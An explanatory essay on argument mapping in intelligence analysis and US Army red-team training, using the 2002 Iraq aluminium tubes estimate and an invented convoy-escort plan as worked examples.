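# Argument mapping in intelligence analysis and military red-team training

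## What an argument map is and how intelligence manuals teach it

An argument map is a box-and-line diagram of the reasons for and objections to one conclusion. The conclusion goes at the top as a full sentence, the other claims go in boxes underneath, and lines between them show which claims support and which oppose. Logicians have drawn such diagrams since the 1820s, and university teachers now use them, usually with software, to teach critical thinking. In the mid-2000s, a few philosophers and officials began to press American intelligence agencies to use them too, hoping that analysts would notice the assumptions behind their judgments.

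### The parts of a map

Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder use a family holiday as an example in their chapter of Blair's *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021). Cut down to four boxes, it looks like this:

- Contention: We should go to Rome for our holiday.
  - Reason: In Rome we can visit your relatives, and we really need to visit your relatives.
  - Objection: We cannot afford the trip.
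    - Rebuttal: There is plenty of money in the children's bank account.

The contention is the single claim at the top, which everything else supports or opposes. Intelligence manuals often call it the lead hypothesis. The reason beneath it consists of two co-premises, claims that support a conclusion only when taken together. The chance to see the relatives is little reason to go if nobody needs to see them, and the need to see them is no reason to choose Rome if they live in Turin. An objection is a claim offered against another claim, as in this map, or against an inference, the step from a reason to what it supports. For example, someone might accept both co-premises but object to the inference because a family visit need not take up the whole holiday. A rebuttal is a claim offered against an objection.

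If somebody adds that Rome is beautiful, that is a separate reason with its own line to the contention, and it still supports the contention even if the relatives move away. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder suggest telling the two cases apart by striking out one claim and asking whether the conclusion could still follow from the other. They also note that students often mistakenly judge arguments in prose by counting the blunders on each side and deciding against the side with more, although a bad reason neither supports nor undermines a conclusion.

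Rationale, the mapping program van Gelder developed, colours reasons green, objections red and rebuttals orange, and its users put unstated claims in square brackets. The program does not check the reasoning, so a user can fill the boxes with questions or sentence fragments and get a tidy diagram that contains no argument.

The bracketed claims, which represent premises the arguer never stated, are a fairly late addition to argument maps. Richard Whately published an early notation in 1826, John Henry Wigmore diagrammed legal evidence in 1913, and Stephen Toulmin's 1958 scheme added the "warrant" that justifies a step from data to claim. In 1973, Stephen Thomas introduced linked premises and, with them, a place on the diagram for unstated premises, which is the feature intelligence trainers care about most.

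### One conclusion in depth, or several side by side

Intelligence manuals class argument mapping among the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that put an analyst's reasoning in a form others can inspect. Colleagues can then review the reasoning, ask questions and make suggestions (Wright et al., 2017, *Argument Mapper*). The best-known of these techniques is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer set out in a 1999 book. An analyst using ACH lists several hypotheses, compares each with the evidence in a table, and looks for inconsistencies. The aim is to eliminate hypotheses, so evidence against one matters more than evidence for it.

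Linda Johansson of the Swedish Defence University briefly uses a case of missing goods in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which can illustrate how analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) differs from argument mapping. If equipment vanished from a warehouse, an analyst using ACH would write theft, clerical error and unrecorded transfer across the top of a table, then go down the evidence, such as an intact lock and a guard's report of an unfamiliar van. An analyst using a map would take "Someone stole the equipment" as the contention and ask how each item bears on it. The van supports theft only if no delivery was due that night. The map shows that co-premise separately, so a colleague can challenge it, whereas the table shows only a mark in one cell. Johansson reports that Gheorghe Tecuci and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2009, arguing that nobody can criticise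 a rating of high or low relevance unless the analyst has spelled out the argument for it. The table's advantage is that it covers all three hypotheses, while a map of the theft hypothesis does not assess clerical error separately.

### Why American intelligence took an interest

In October 2002 the American agencies issued an estimate that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could find the weapons after the invasion, and a presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, reported on the failure in 2005. Lengbeyer (2014), in *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community*, quotes its general finding that many finished reports were "loosely reasoned, ill-supported, and poorly communicated". Worse, in the commissioners' view, too many reports obscured how little the agencies knew and how far the conclusions rested on inference and assumption. One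 example was the argument that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme. The commissioners wanted analysts to flag the premises and baseline assumptions of each judgment, so that policymakers would see where an assessment might be weak and analysts would have to put into words what they had been assuming.

Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's drive to improve its analysis in the 1990s, had already promoted "linchpin analysis", which required writers to spell out the assumptions underlying an argument (Sheen, *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) traces many of the later reforms back further, to experiments of the 1970s that the agencies dropped and had to rediscover.

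Congress gave the demand legal force before the commission reported. According to National Intelligence University, the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq estimate prompted a 2004 law that requires officials to evaluate intelligence reports for the quality of their analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007 and replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015), also numbered ICD 203. The sixth of the 2015 directive's nine tradecraft standards requires "clear and logical argumentation", with a main message up front, judgments supported by relevant information and coherent reasoning, and an acknowledgement of significant contrary information. The third requires analysts to state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information,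 and to explain the implications for the judgment if the assumption proves wrong.

Both requirements describe things a map makes easy to see, and Johansson says mapping would mainly support four of the standards. But ODNI doesn't prescribe a technique for meeting them, so an analyst complies equally well by writing careful prose that states its assumptions and acknowledges contrary evidence.

The case for mapping in particular came from outside the directive, in a 2005 article by Steven Rieber and Neil Thomason in the CIA's journal. They argued that reformers should begin with the existing scientific research on human judgment, and identified argument mapping as one of the most promising methods. They also proposed a national institute, modeled on the National Institutes of Health, to test methods of analysis. Rieber later worked in ODNI's standards office. By his account, which Lengbeyer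 repeats, analysts at the time received one or two weeks of training in critical thinking, while those learning a foreign language could expect one or two years of full-time study.

Thomason, at the University of Melbourne, then led a pilot project to build a mapping course for analysts, with money from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research-funding body. The course relied on extensive practice, a method called "Lots of Argument Mapping Practice". Van Gelder, also at Melbourne, supplied much of the software and research the movement relied on. Some of the early enthusiasm came from people who were selling mapping software as well as arguing for the method; the Australian makers of one such program, Rationale, later sold it to a Dutch company. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine the evidence closely, though not to dismiss it.

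### What the government primers contain

Two official handbooks appeared during this campaign. The contents list of the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) has sixteen entries, none of which is argument mapping. They include ways of framing the question, checks on sources and relevance, timelines, matrices, link charts, event trees and weighted ranking.

The omission has limited significance because, in the foreword, the Defense Intelligence Agency presents the primer as a companion to one from the CIA's Sherman Kent School and says that it repeats a technique only where the two agencies differ over its use. A CIA primer therefore existed first, although Lengbeyer supposes that the CIA modelled its 2009 version on the defence one. Classroom teaching may also have covered more than the handbooks. Johansson, drawing on a 2018 textbook by Noel Hendrickson, writes that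 training programmes at both agencies use argument mapping.

The relevant exercise in the CIA's 2009 primer is the Key Assumptions Check, in which analysts articulate all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for their current view to hold. The primer warns that a political analyst studying a developing country's stability might unconsciously assume stable oil prices, and it advises analysts to recheck such assumptions before settling on a judgment. Lengbeyer thinks this is a good idea but criticizes the primer for giving no practical advice on how to find a premise that nobody has stated.

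Teachers of argument mapping do have a procedure for this, which Davies, Barnett and van Gelder give as two rules. Under the Rabbit Rule, named for the trick of pulling a rabbit out of an empty hat, every term in a conclusion must also appear in a premise below it. Under the Holding Hands Rule, any term that appears in one premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise.

The rules work on the primer's example. Suppose the contention is "This government will stay in power next year", and the analyst's stated reason is "A government stays in power as long as oil money pays for its subsidies." The words "this government" and "next year" appear in the contention but not in the reason, and "oil money pays for its subsidies" appears in the reason but not in the contention. Only one sort of sentence repairs both faults, such as "Oil money will pay for this government's subsidies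 next year." Adding it to the map puts the assumption about oil prices, or at least a claim that leads straight to it, in a box where a colleague can object to it.

Lengbeyer concedes early on that the method cannot find every hidden consideration. Some have no verbal connection to the reasons an analyst has already given, so no mechanical rule will find them. For example, matching terms about oil and subsidies will not reveal that soldiers are planning a coup.

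### Pherson and Heuer's eight steps

The fullest instructions for analysts are in a commercial handbook by two CIA veterans, Pherson and Heuer's *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. Its third edition covers sixty-six techniques, and argument mapping is one of them. Johansson reproduces the procedure from the 2021 text. In outline:

1. Write the lead hypothesis at the top as a single sentence.
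2. Draw boxes below it for the key reasons why it is true and the key objections to it.
3. Use green lines to join the reasons to the claims they support.
4. Look for counterevidence that is inconsistent with a reason, and join it to that reason with a red line.
5. Look for objections to the main claim or to key conclusions, and join these with red lines too.
6. Look for counterevidence that supports the objections, and again use red lines.
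7. Add any rebuttals with orange lines. An objection or item of counterevidence that has no rebuttal suggests a flaw in the argument.
8. Evaluate the whole for clarity and completeness, making sure that the red-lined claims have orange-line rebuttals. If a reason can be rebutted, the argument is without merit.

The handbook's colours resemble Rationale's but have slightly different meanings. In step 6, a red line joins an objection to a claim that supports it, so red shows which side of the larger question a claim is on. In Rationale, green marks a reason and red an objection, whichever side of the larger question they support. Johansson finds the handbook's colour scheme convoluted, and an analyst who uses both could easily misread a map.

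Step 8 is the weakest part of the procedure. Its first half only requires each objection to have a rebuttal, so an analyst could satisfy it with a poor one. The Rome map meets this requirement because the objection about money has a rebuttal, shown by the orange line, even though the parents should not use the children's savings. The second half is too strict if it means that one defeated reason defeats the whole argument, since another, independent reason may still support the contention.

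The eight steps do not include identifying the unstated co-premise a reason needs, even though Pherson and Heuer list help in recognising assumptions and spotting gaps in knowledge among the benefits of mapping. An analyst who followed the steps exactly would collect reasons, objections and replies, but could still leave the assumption about oil prices unstated, as the CIA primer did.

They also claim that mapping helps analysts organise their thoughts and readers keep to the key points, and that in a group it brings out a variety of views and so reduces groupthink. They call it an ideal tool for questions of cause and effect, where analysts may mistake correlation for causation. They say it also counters the habits of ignoring base rates (how common something is in general), reading too much into small samples, and clinging to a judgment against the evidence. The last claim is plausible,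 since the method has a separate step for counterevidence. The claim about base rates is harder to believe, because no step includes checking them and the benefit depends on the analyst already thinking to do so. All of these claims are predictions about how people will behave, and only experiments can settle them.

Pherson and Heuer say an analyst should first run ACH to compare the hypotheses and then map the one it favours. This order fits what each technique does, and Johansson endorses it. Pherson and Heuer add that the map "increases confidence in the result of both analyses". It should do so only if the mapping could have counted against the favoured hypothesis. An analyst who carries the same evidence and the same unexamined assumptions from the ACH table to the map has not checked the work a second time.

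### Newer editions and guidance

Little published in 2026 changes this account. *Critical Thinking for Strategic Intelligence*, Randolph Pherson's other textbook, written with Katherine Pherson, reached its fourth edition that year. One part of the book, "What Is My Argument?", has chapters on key assumptions, making a case and alternative hypotheses, and the book includes the aluminium tubes as a case study. Argument mapping appears in none of the twenty chapter titles, though a chapter may still teach it.

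ICD 203 remains on ODNI's list of *Intelligence Community Directives*, and an amendment now requires agency heads to ensure that analysts are trained in its standards every year. The amended directive still doesn't prescribe a technique. Recent articles in the CIA's journal address other problems. In *Analogical Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis*, Handy offers a method for choosing historical analogies. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson worries that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility make deep understanding harder to sustain. Analysts can still learn mapping at the University of Melbourne's Hunt Lab, whose course *Argument Mapping and Logical Writing* covers how to analyse the structure of reasoning and justify an assessment concisely.

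## Mapping the argument about Iraq's aluminium tubes

Lengbeyer's worked example, which follows a template of Rieber's, also concerns the aluminium tubes that the WMD Commission discussed in 2005. In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength alloy called 7075-T6. The tubes could be used as bodies for small artillery rockets or as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), most agencies treated Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, along with its attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, as "compelling evidence" that it was reviving its enrichment effort. They were wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq reports that the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after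 1991 and had most likely wanted the tubes for rockets.

### Building the map

Lengbeyer begins with a short paragraph of prose that represents the reasoning of most analysts who reached the majority view. Roughly, it argues that Iraq has reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme because, in outrageous defiance of the world, it is seeking high-strength tubes. Their alloy and tight tolerances (the small margins of error allowed in manufacture) make them suitable for centrifuges but not for conventional rockets. Lengbeyer drops the remark about defiance, which has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true, and starts with two boxes:

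- Contention: Iraq has reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme.
  - Reason: Iraq is seeking high-strength aluminium tubes.

A country can buy tubes without building a bomb, so the reason needs a co-premise that the paragraph never states: Iraq will use the tubes for nuclear weapons. The rest of the paragraph supports this co-premise. Lengbeyer first puts three claims beneath it: that the tubes are suitable for centrifuges, that centrifuges can make highly enriched uranium, and that such uranium can go into weapons. These show only that Iraq could use the tubes for weapons, so Lengbeyer replaces the first claim with "Iraq will use the tubes for centrifuges" and moves the suitability claim down a level, as part of the case for it.

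This is the most useful correction in the exercise because the real analysts made the same mistake. Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the WMD Commission found that this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to think they had evidence of a revived programme. The claim that the tubes were suitable was itself doubtful. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested them for the CIA and concluded that using them to enrich uranium was possible but far from ideal. In a June 2001 document, the CIA stated that the tubes' dimensions matched a 1950s centrifuge design known as the Zippe, but Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* quotes a Senate finding that the tubes matched none of Zippe's designs.

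If the tubes suit other uses equally well, their suitability for centrifuges is little reason to expect that use. Lengbeyer adds the claim that they do not suit rockets and gives two separate reasons for it, the alloy and the tolerances. The argument still depends on two more unstated co-premises, that Iraq has no other use in mind and that it will put the tubes to a use they suit. The first was open to question from the start. According to a book passage in National Review, an Iraqi agent trying to free a seized shipment said the tubes were for racing-car parts in Lebanon.

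The map below includes the Commission's two objections, with some wording shortened. Claims side by side under the same box are co-premises, except the two labelled as separate reasons.

- Contention: Iraq has reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme.
  - Iraq is seeking high-strength aluminium tubes.
  - Iraq will use the tubes for nuclear weapons. (unstated)
    - Iraq will use the tubes for centrifuges. (unstated)
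      - The tubes suit centrifuges.
      - The tubes do not suit conventional rockets.
        - Separate reason: The tubes are 7075-T6 aluminium, and that alloy does not suit conventional rockets.
          - Objection: Many countries, including Iraq, have built rockets from it.
        - Separate reason: The tolerances are tighter than rockets need, and Iraq would not ask for tighter tolerances than it needs. (second half unstated)
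          - Objection: Iraq had reverse-engineered its rocket from an Italian model.
      - Iraq has no other use for the tubes. (unstated)
      - Iraq will put the tubes to a use they suit. (unstated)
    - Centrifuges can make highly enriched uranium.
    - Highly enriched uranium can go into nuclear weapons.

The map is still unfinished. The last two claims are about what centrifuges and uranium can do, so "can" needs to be corrected to "will" there too. Lengbeyer also asks whether Iraq might have had another use for enriched uranium.

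The top of the map also has a gap that Lengbeyer does not discuss. The word "reconstituted" appears in the contention but in neither premise below it, which breaks the Rabbit Rule. According to the Commission, the agencies used the word to mean that Iraq was restoring its ability to enrich uranium, which an order for centrifuge rotors would suggest. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) wanted evidence of an "integrated and comprehensive approach" to acquiring weapons, though it accepted that Iraq was making at least a limited effort. INR and the majority therefore disagreed partly over the definition of "reconstituted", which an analyst who applied the rule strictly would have had to write down.

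### How far each objection travels

The alloy objection is well supported. The Commission reports that Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries have used 7075-T6 in rockets, and that Iraq had used it in its own 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, and told inspectors so in 1996. Lengbeyer traces the objection's effect before adding the tolerances to the map. At that stage the alloy is the only support for the claim that the tubes do not suit rockets, so without it each claim leading up to the contention loses its support in turn. On the finished map, the tolerances still support the claim about rockets, so the claims above it keep their support.

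The objection to the tolerances is that Iraq was copying an Italian rocket, and the Commission explains why that matters. Energy Department experts told the Senate that inexperienced engineers often specify needlessly tight tolerances when they copy equipment, so Iraq might well have asked for more precision than its rockets needed. Once this objection also succeeds, nothing on the map supports the claim about rockets, which weakens the conclusion at the top.

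The two objections remove the support for the claim that the tubes do not suit rockets, but they do not show that the claim is false. Another of the Commission's findings does show this, because the tubes Iraq wanted had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in the Nasser 81. This objection belongs directly under the claim about rockets, since it would succeed even if both reasons below the claim were sound. Lengbeyer's map does not include it.

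Some evidence also fits the rocket explanation poorly. Just before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality, Iraqi-made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

Lengbeyer also points out that one text allows several maps. An analyst could replace the last two unstated co-premises with the comparative claims that the tubes suit centrifuges better than any other use and that Iraq will choose the use they suit best. The choice affects which objections work. If other countries make rockets from the alloy, it must be suitable for rockets, but the tubes might still be better suited to centrifuges. To defeat the comparative version, a critic needs the evidence on dimensions and the Oak Ridge results.

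### Whether a map would have found the objections in 2002

Lengbeyer took both objections from an inquiry that reported after the answer was known, which may make the method look more powerful than it is. But much of the material already existed in 2002. Department of Energy analysts wrote in *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note dated 13 September, that the tubes closely resembled Iraq's earlier rocket casings. International inspectors had found more than 66,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in 1996, and had reportedly confirmed that the factory was making rockets. Iraq had also tested the new tubes under pressure, as rocket makers do, whereas centrifuge builders would run spin tests. The samples had an anodised coating, which is standard on missiles but unnecessary or even troublesome in a centrifuge.

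INR accepted the Energy Department's technical judgment and added that Iraq was seeking very large quantities of tubes and making unusually little effort to keep this secret. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, a Senate committee later concluded that the information available to the agencies had indicated that the tubes were for rockets.

On the other side, the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, thought it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets, and its opinion made CIA analysts more confident. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. They later said they had not received the Energy Department's reports and had no access to the inspectors' information. If they had drawn a map, a colleague might have seen the box about the alloy and asked whether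 anyone had ever built a rocket from it, but somebody would still have had to find the answer in another agency's files.

The CIA's mistake was closer to a refusal to look for more evidence. Parts of the intelligence community knew that Iraq had probably copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency rejected the suggestion in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. It was also ready to dismiss as a cover story Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets.

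On a map, "cover story" would be a rebuttal, and an analyst following Pherson and Heuer's eight steps could draw its orange line and consider the objection answered. But the rebuttal addresses only what Iraq said about the tubes, and does little to explain the 66,000 that inspectors had found six years earlier. A reviewer who saw the rebuttal next to the objection might have noticed the mismatch. This is the best argument for mapping in 2002, but it assumes that the people involved would have included someone from the Energy Department or someone who had read its note.

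People outside government had less chance of learning about the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the public version of the estimate did not mention the two departments' dissents on the tubes, and that it generally used phrases such as "most analysts assess" where agencies disagreed.

### What remains when the tubes argument fails

The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for rockets but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. On a map, these would be separate reasons under the same contention, and the objections to the tubes argument would not apply to them.

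The last of Pherson and Heuer's eight steps, to judge an argument without merit if its reason can be rebutted, gives the wrong result here. An analyst who applied it to the whole case would have stopped once the tubes argument failed, without examining the magnets or the uranium. An analyst who applied it lower in the map would have rejected the claim about rockets once the alloy objection succeeded, even though the tolerances still supported that claim. Johansson raises a related doubt about the seventh step, under which an objection without a rebuttal suggests a flaw in "the argument". It is unclear whether this means the whole map or one box. The eighth step works for co-premises and should be used only for them.

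The Energy Department could justifiably keep its conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme if its other reasons were good enough, but the Commission thought they were not. Analysts had linked the magnets to Iraq's missile programme, and some of the uranium reporting rested on forged documents. An Energy Department analyst admitted to the Commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

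In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence other than the tubes, and CIA analysts included the African uranium reports in their reply. One analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he would have left the reports out of the agency's best evidence, but lowered his threshold when asked what else there was. A map would have kept the uranium reports separate from the tubes, but it would not have stopped him from lowering his threshold.

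### One contention and no numbers

Johansson argues that a map should have one main claim, which is not a reason for anything else on the map. Otherwise two or more maps merge, and the reader loses the clear view a map is meant to give. Rival hypotheses each need their own map. The tubes case supports this advice, because Lengbeyer's map includes rockets only as something to rule out. A second map, with "Iraq wants the tubes for rockets" at the top, would have had an obvious place for the coating, the pressure tests and the matching dimensions.

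Johansson also opposes putting a probability in every box. Some boxes contain value judgments, such as the claim that an action is wrong, and it is unclear what a 70% chance of that would mean. A calculated result such as 32% can also look more trustworthy than the guesses behind it. She would rather ask whether a belief is justified, but she leaves the criteria for that to future research. Her objection about value judgments matters little for this map, which contains none. She also says that matters of fact have nothing to do with probability, but whether an alloy suits rockets is a matter of fact, and analysts were uncertain and wrong about it.

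*Argument Mapper*, a web-based program for intelligence analysts, takes the opposite approach on both questions. Users can put rival hypotheses on one map, and the program calculates how strongly the evidence supports each. The analyst rates every item of evidence for credibility and relevance on a six-point scale from "no support" to "very high", and the program uses the lower of the two ratings. A claim gets the lowest rating among the items beneath it if it needs all of them, and the highest if any one would be enough. When some evidence supports a claim and some refutes it, the program uses a lookup table.

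The program would handle the argument about the tubes better than the eighth step does. If both reasons about rockets were rated "no support", that branch would add no support to the claim above it, while the magnets and the other evidence would keep their own ratings. But the designers have not shown that the program improves judgment. Sixteen analysts used an early version to argue about the aviator Amelia Earhart's disappearance. All of them found it easy to use, but the questionnaire did not test whether it improved their conclusions.

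The designers avoid numerical probabilities because many intelligence questions concern one-off events whose possible outcomes nobody can list. But their method can overstate the likelihood of a series of steps, such as the three from the tubes to a bomb. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that Iraq will use the tubes for centrifuges, 80% likely that it will then use the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium, and 80% likely that it will then use the uranium for weapons. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. *Argument Mapper* rates three "high" steps together as "high", and would do the same for ten, although ten steps at 80% have a combined probability of only 11%.

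The 51% measures the chance that Iraq completes all three steps from these tubes to weapons, provided that the three estimates are right. It does not measure the chance that Iraq has a nuclear programme, because Iraq could have one without the tubes. If the analyst puts the chance of that at 30% when the three steps are not completed, the total chance of a programme is 0.512 + 0.488 × 0.3, or about 66%. The 51% also does not show how good the evidence behind each 80% is. An analyst who read the Energy Department's note might cut the first estimate to 20%, which would lower the result to 13%.

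Bayesian methods revise a probability as evidence comes in, and they require an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 50% probability that Iraq has revived its nuclear programme, and thinks a revived programme would make Iraq 90% likely to seek such tubes. If Iraq has no use for the tubes in rockets, it might be only 10% likely to seek them without a nuclear programme, and the order would raise the probability of a revived programme to 90%. If its rocket factory needs them anyway, it might be 80% likely to seek them without a nuclear programme, and the order would raise the probability only to 53%. These figures show how much of the case depended on the claim about rockets.

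Johansson describes work by Schrag and colleagues, who turn whole argument maps into Bayesian networks and calculate a probability for every box. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) explains that a Bayesian network is a diagram that shows variables and which of them are independent of one another. Johansson also cites Dhami and Mandel, who favour numbers because people understand the word "high" differently. They argue that numbers need not create false precision, because a writer can make a numerical estimate as vague as necessary.

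However, an analyst has to supply many probabilities for a full network. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013), which builds networks from arguments in Toulmin's style, requires one for every combination of causes. If the four co-premises beneath "Iraq will use the tubes for centrifuges" were treated as its causes, the analyst would need sixteen probabilities for that one box.

Some methods reduce the work by assuming that the probabilities of different arguments are independent. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) makes this assumption and cites tests on synthetic data in which dependencies often made little difference. They would have mattered for the tubes. CIA analysts had grown more confident partly because of the Army centre's opinion, so treating the two judgements as independent would have counted some of the same evidence twice. Johansson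 allows that numbers may suit some boxes. For the tubes, the most useful number would have been an estimate of how likely Iraq was to order them if it had no nuclear programme.

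## Argument analysis in American and British red-team handbooks

A red team is a group assigned to challenge its own side's plans, assumptions and conclusions. In 2002, for example, a red team might have pressed the CIA to get the specifications of the Medusa rocket. The WMD Commission encouraged intelligence agencies to set up such groups and wrote that they must be "licensed to be troublesome". The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's red-team school, reprinted the passage in the sixth version of its manual, the *Red Team Handbook* (2012).

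Soldiers also use "red team" for people who play the enemy in an exercise. A decision-support red team instead examines its own commander's plan for weak reasoning and predictable habits, and looks for alternatives the staff have missed. Version 6 gives an example of a predictable habit from Somalia, where a militia commander told a reporter that nobody should use a tactic more than twice, and that the Americans had already done basically the same thing six times.

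### What the Army's school taught

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) started in 2005 and was based at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. According to version 7 of its *Red Teaming Handbook*, also known as *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*, the school taught students to support planning and review existing plans. It left playing the enemy to the Army's intelligence school.

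The curriculum covered self-awareness, cultural empathy, critical thinking, and ways to stop a group from agreeing too easily. Students kept daily journals and told the class their life stories, because the school thought people should understand the errors in their own thinking before they pointed out anyone else's. Graduates would sit in on staff planning and comment quietly, going to the commander only if the staff dismissed something critical to the mission. Version 7 warns that this cannot work under a dictatorial commander, or with a team of people the organisation can easily spare.

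Versions 6, 7 and 9 of the UFMCS manual have no entry for argument mapping. Each includes argument deconstruction, a list of questions to ask about a written or spoken argument. UFMCS acknowledges in version 9, the later *Red Team Handbook*, that it drew the list from Browne and Keeley's textbook *Asking the Right Questions*. Argument deconstruction is one of forty-eight tools in that version, most of which do not concern the structure of arguments.

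### Twelve questions about one plan

Version 6 calls its list the Argument Deconstruction Framework and files it under imaginative thinking, next to brainstorming. It has twelve main questions but no worked example. Here is a short invented plan to try them on:

> Drone patrols have made the valley road secure. Attacks on our convoys have halved since the patrols began in August, and patrols had the same effect on the northern road last year. We should therefore stop sending armoured escorts, which damage village streets and which the brigade needs elsewhere.

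In order, and with some wording shortened, the questions and their answers are:

1. *What is the argument?* The issue is whether convoys need escorts, and the conclusion is that they do not. Under this heading the reader also looks for the author's point of view, checks that the author has defined the right problem, and picks out vague or emotionally loaded words. "Secure" is vague, since it could mean fewer attacks or none.
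2. *Are there any value conflicts?* The plan puts village streets and the brigade's other tasks ahead of the drivers' safety, without acknowledging the choice.
3. *Are there any prescriptive assumptions, about how things should be?* The brigade should avoid damaging the streets.
4. *Are there any descriptive assumptions, about how things are?* The patrols caused the fall in attacks.
5. *Are there any fallacies?* The plan treats the patrols as the cause because the fall came after them.
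6. *Does the author use heuristics, or rules of thumb?* The author assumes that what worked on one road will work on another.
7. *How good is the evidence?* The plan relies on one statistic and one analogy. The framework also lists intuition, personal experience, testimonials, authorities, personal observation and research studies as kinds of evidence to look for.
8. *Are there any rival causes?* Many of the militia's fighters may have gone home in August for the harvest.
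9. *Are the statistics deceptive?* Attacks could have halved from twelve to six or from two to one.
10. *Is any significant information missing?* The plan does not give the number of convoys. Suppose the brigade sent sixty in July and thirty in September, while attacks fell from twelve to six. The militia would still have attacked one convoy in five.
11. *Is any other conclusion reasonable?* The brigade could keep the escorts until the harvest is over and then count the attacks again.
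12. *What are the implications of accepting the argument?* When bad weather grounds the drones, the convoys will have no protection at all.

A list of seventeen common fallacies follows the questions. It includes the one in this plan under its Latin name, *post hoc ergo propter hoc*. Another entry, "neglect of a common cause", applies when a third factor explains two events that seem to be connected.

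### What a map shows and what it leaves out

A map of the same plan might look like this, with the harvest added as an objection:

- Contention: The brigade should stop sending armoured escorts with convoys on the valley road.
  - Separate reason: Drone patrols have made the valley road secure, and convoys on a secure road do not need armoured escorts. (second half unstated)
    - Separate reason: Attacks have halved since the patrols began in August, and the patrols caused the fall. (second half unstated)
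      - Objection: Many of the militia's fighters went home in August for the harvest.
    - Separate reason: Patrols made the northern road secure last year, and the valley road is similar in the ways that matter. (second half unstated)
  - Separate reason: Escorts damage village streets, and the brigade should avoid damaging them. (second half unstated)
  - Separate reason: The brigade needs the armoured vehicles elsewhere.

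The reader can answer part of the first question from the map, which shows the conclusion and the reasons at once. The reader can also answer the third and fourth if whoever drew the map wrote out the unstated co-premises. The fallacy appears as an unsupported claim that the patrols caused the fall, so a colleague can challenge it without knowing the fallacy's Latin name. The analogy with the northern road becomes a claim that somebody could check by comparing the two roads.

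Unlike the twelve questions, the map also shows how much depends on each answer. If the harvest explains the fall in attacks, the first reason for calling the road secure fails, but the northern road still offers some support. If that support fails too, the street damage and the brigade's other needs still support the contention. A commander could then ask whether those two reasons would justify sending convoys without escorts on a dangerous road.

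Ambiguous words are harder to catch on an argument map. In the claim about drone patrols, "secure" means fewer attacks, but in the co-premise beside it, the word has to mean that convoys are safe without escorts. The Rabbit Rule and the Holding Hands Rule do not reveal this change because they match words, and the word is the same in both places. A tidy diagram might make the argument look better connected than it is. A reader who checks the plan for vague words is more likely to notice the problem.

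The map shows only part of the value conflict. It includes the streets and the brigade's other needs but leaves out the drivers' safety, because that isn't in the plan. Someone could add it as an objection, but the map would still not show how much damage to the streets is justified to prevent one convoy ambush.

The map also has no empty box to show that the number of convoys is missing. To notice the omission, somebody has to wonder what else could have halved. Likewise, the harvest is on the map only because it came up under the eighth question. Keeping the escorts for now, which the eleventh question covers, is a rival conclusion and needs its own map. The grounded drones, covered by the twelfth, are a consequence of the contention. A map includes only what bears on the contention, so someone would have to turn that consequence into an objection to include it.

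A red team could sensibly do both, starting with the questions because they bring in material the author left out. The map can then show which answers threaten the plan. None of the three American versions suggests this combination.

### How the American list changed

Version 7, from about 2015, keeps the questions almost unchanged. It adds definitions of "premise" and "thesis", and tells readers to judge whether each assumption is good as well as find it. Readers also check for numbers given without percentages, and vice versa. UFMCS moved the fallacies to a separate entry and dropped the reminder about loaded language.

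The list in version 9, from about 2018, has sixteen steps. The new ones cover the author's purpose, key questions and inferences, and the implications from the author's point of view. Value conflicts, fallacies and vague terms now share one step, and the contents list no longer has an entry for fallacies. UFMCS also suggests that readers use the list to find gaps in their own arguments.

Version 9 does include mind mapping, which is easy to confuse with argument mapping. A mind map arranges related ideas around a central topic, but its lines need not mean that one idea supports another. For example, a mind map could link "convoys" to drones, weather and villages without containing an argument.

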